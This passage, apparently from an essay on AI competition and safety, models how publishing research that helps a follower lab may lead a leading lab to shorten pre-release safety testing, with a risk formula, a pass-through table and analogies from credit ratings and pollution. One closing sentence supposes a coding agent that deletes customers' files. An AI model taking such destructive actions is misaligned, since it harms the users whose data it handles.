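Suppose the risk that a leader's release causes serious harm is 2% × exp(−*t*/3), where *t* is the number of months of testing. Without testing, the risk is 2 percent, and each month of testing removes about 28 percent of the remaining risk. Testing for 2.5 months instead of 3 raises the risk at release from about 0.74 percent to about 0.87 percent.

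Suppose a published finding shortens the leader's lead by one month and adds 0.05 percentage points of direct risk, because a follower uses it to build a stronger model. If *p* is pass-through, the leader tests for 3 − *p* months, and its own risk rises by 0.74 × (exp(*p*/3) − 1) percentage points. This increase equals the direct risk when *p* is about 0.2, so the indirect effect is larger if the leader cuts more than about six days of testing.

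| Pass-through | Months of testing | Leader's risk | Indirect effect (percentage points) | Direct and indirect effects together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.62% | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.74% | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.79% | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.87% | +0.13 | +0.18 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.03% | +0.29 | +0.34 |

If pass-through is zero, only the direct risk remains. If it is negative, the leader responds to the follower's progress by testing for longer, for instance to protect its reputation for safety. If pass-through is below about −0.2, the extra testing outweighs the direct risk and the finding makes the world slightly safer.

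The threshold of 0.2 varies with how long the leader normally tests. It falls to about 0.1 for a leader that tests for only one month, because the first weeks of testing remove the most risk, and rises to about 0.5 for one that tests for six months. If three leaders each lose a month and react in the same way, a pass-through of about 0.07 is enough. The direct risk matters just as much. If the follower's model adds more than about 0.3 percentage points of risk, which is possible for an open-weight model that people can misuse for years, the direct effect is larger than the effect of a single leader cutting a full month of testing. The size of the finding matters less, since one that takes only three days from the leader and adds a tenth of the direct risk has almost the same threshold.

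Pass-through may also be very uneven, as it would be under Anthropic's current policy on delays. If four findings out of five have no effect on the leader and the fifth shortens its testing by a full month, the average indirect effect is 0.06 percentage points, slightly more than if every finding had a pass-through of 0.2. So a researcher who sees no reaction to most papers can't conclude that the average effect is small.

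Nobody has measured pass-through at an AI company. The release of GPT-5.2 is consistent with a low value, while the short tests of o3 suggest a higher one if competition is the reason they were short. The formula also assumes that testing always helps, but no test would catch some dangers, and others appear only after a release. If half of the 2 percent were a risk that testing can't reduce, the threshold would rise to almost 0.4.

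### How followers can raise standards

Negative pass-through can happen in practice. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk and more informative after a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, began rating the same companies. S&P earns its money from the companies it rates, which like high ratings, while Egan-Jones earns its from investors, who need accurate ones. A competitor with a reason to do the job better can therefore improve an established firm's work.

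AI companies have also sometimes copied each other's openness, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in giving evaluators access and disclosing perplexity figures. The two companies were at roughly the same level in both cases, so these examples are better evidence that leaders imitate each other than that a follower can influence a leader. A follower that markets itself on safety might have more influence, since customers could ask why the leader doesn't offer the same protection.

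Followers also make outside scrutiny easier when they release their models' weights. Researchers can test these models for as long as they like, without asking a company for access or letting its lawyers read the report. Some of the flaws they find and the test methods they develop will also apply to the leader's models.

The benefit of this kind of safety research could exceed the direct risk calculated above. Suppose the finding that helps the follower also makes each month of the leader's testing 10 percent more productive. If the leader still tests for three months, its risk falls by 0.07 percentage points, more than the 0.05 points of direct risk. But if pass-through is 0.2, the benefit shrinks to about 0.02 points and the finding does more harm than good. The argument is therefore strongest for research that clearly improves testing or safeguards, and weak for a cheaper training method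 that might someday help safety researchers.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may wait for a follower to catch up, but no leading AI company is known to have done this.

Competition probably improves safety most where poor safety hurts customers. In Chile, the arrival of a competitor led to about 20 percent more fine-particle pollution nearby, although this estimate is imprecise and the effect faded after two years. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents, perhaps because drivers have their own reasons to fix bad brakes. AI customers will likewise punish a company whose coding agent deletes their files, but they have much less reason to leave one whose model might help a stranger make a biological weapon. Safety frameworks exist mainly for risks like the biological weapon.
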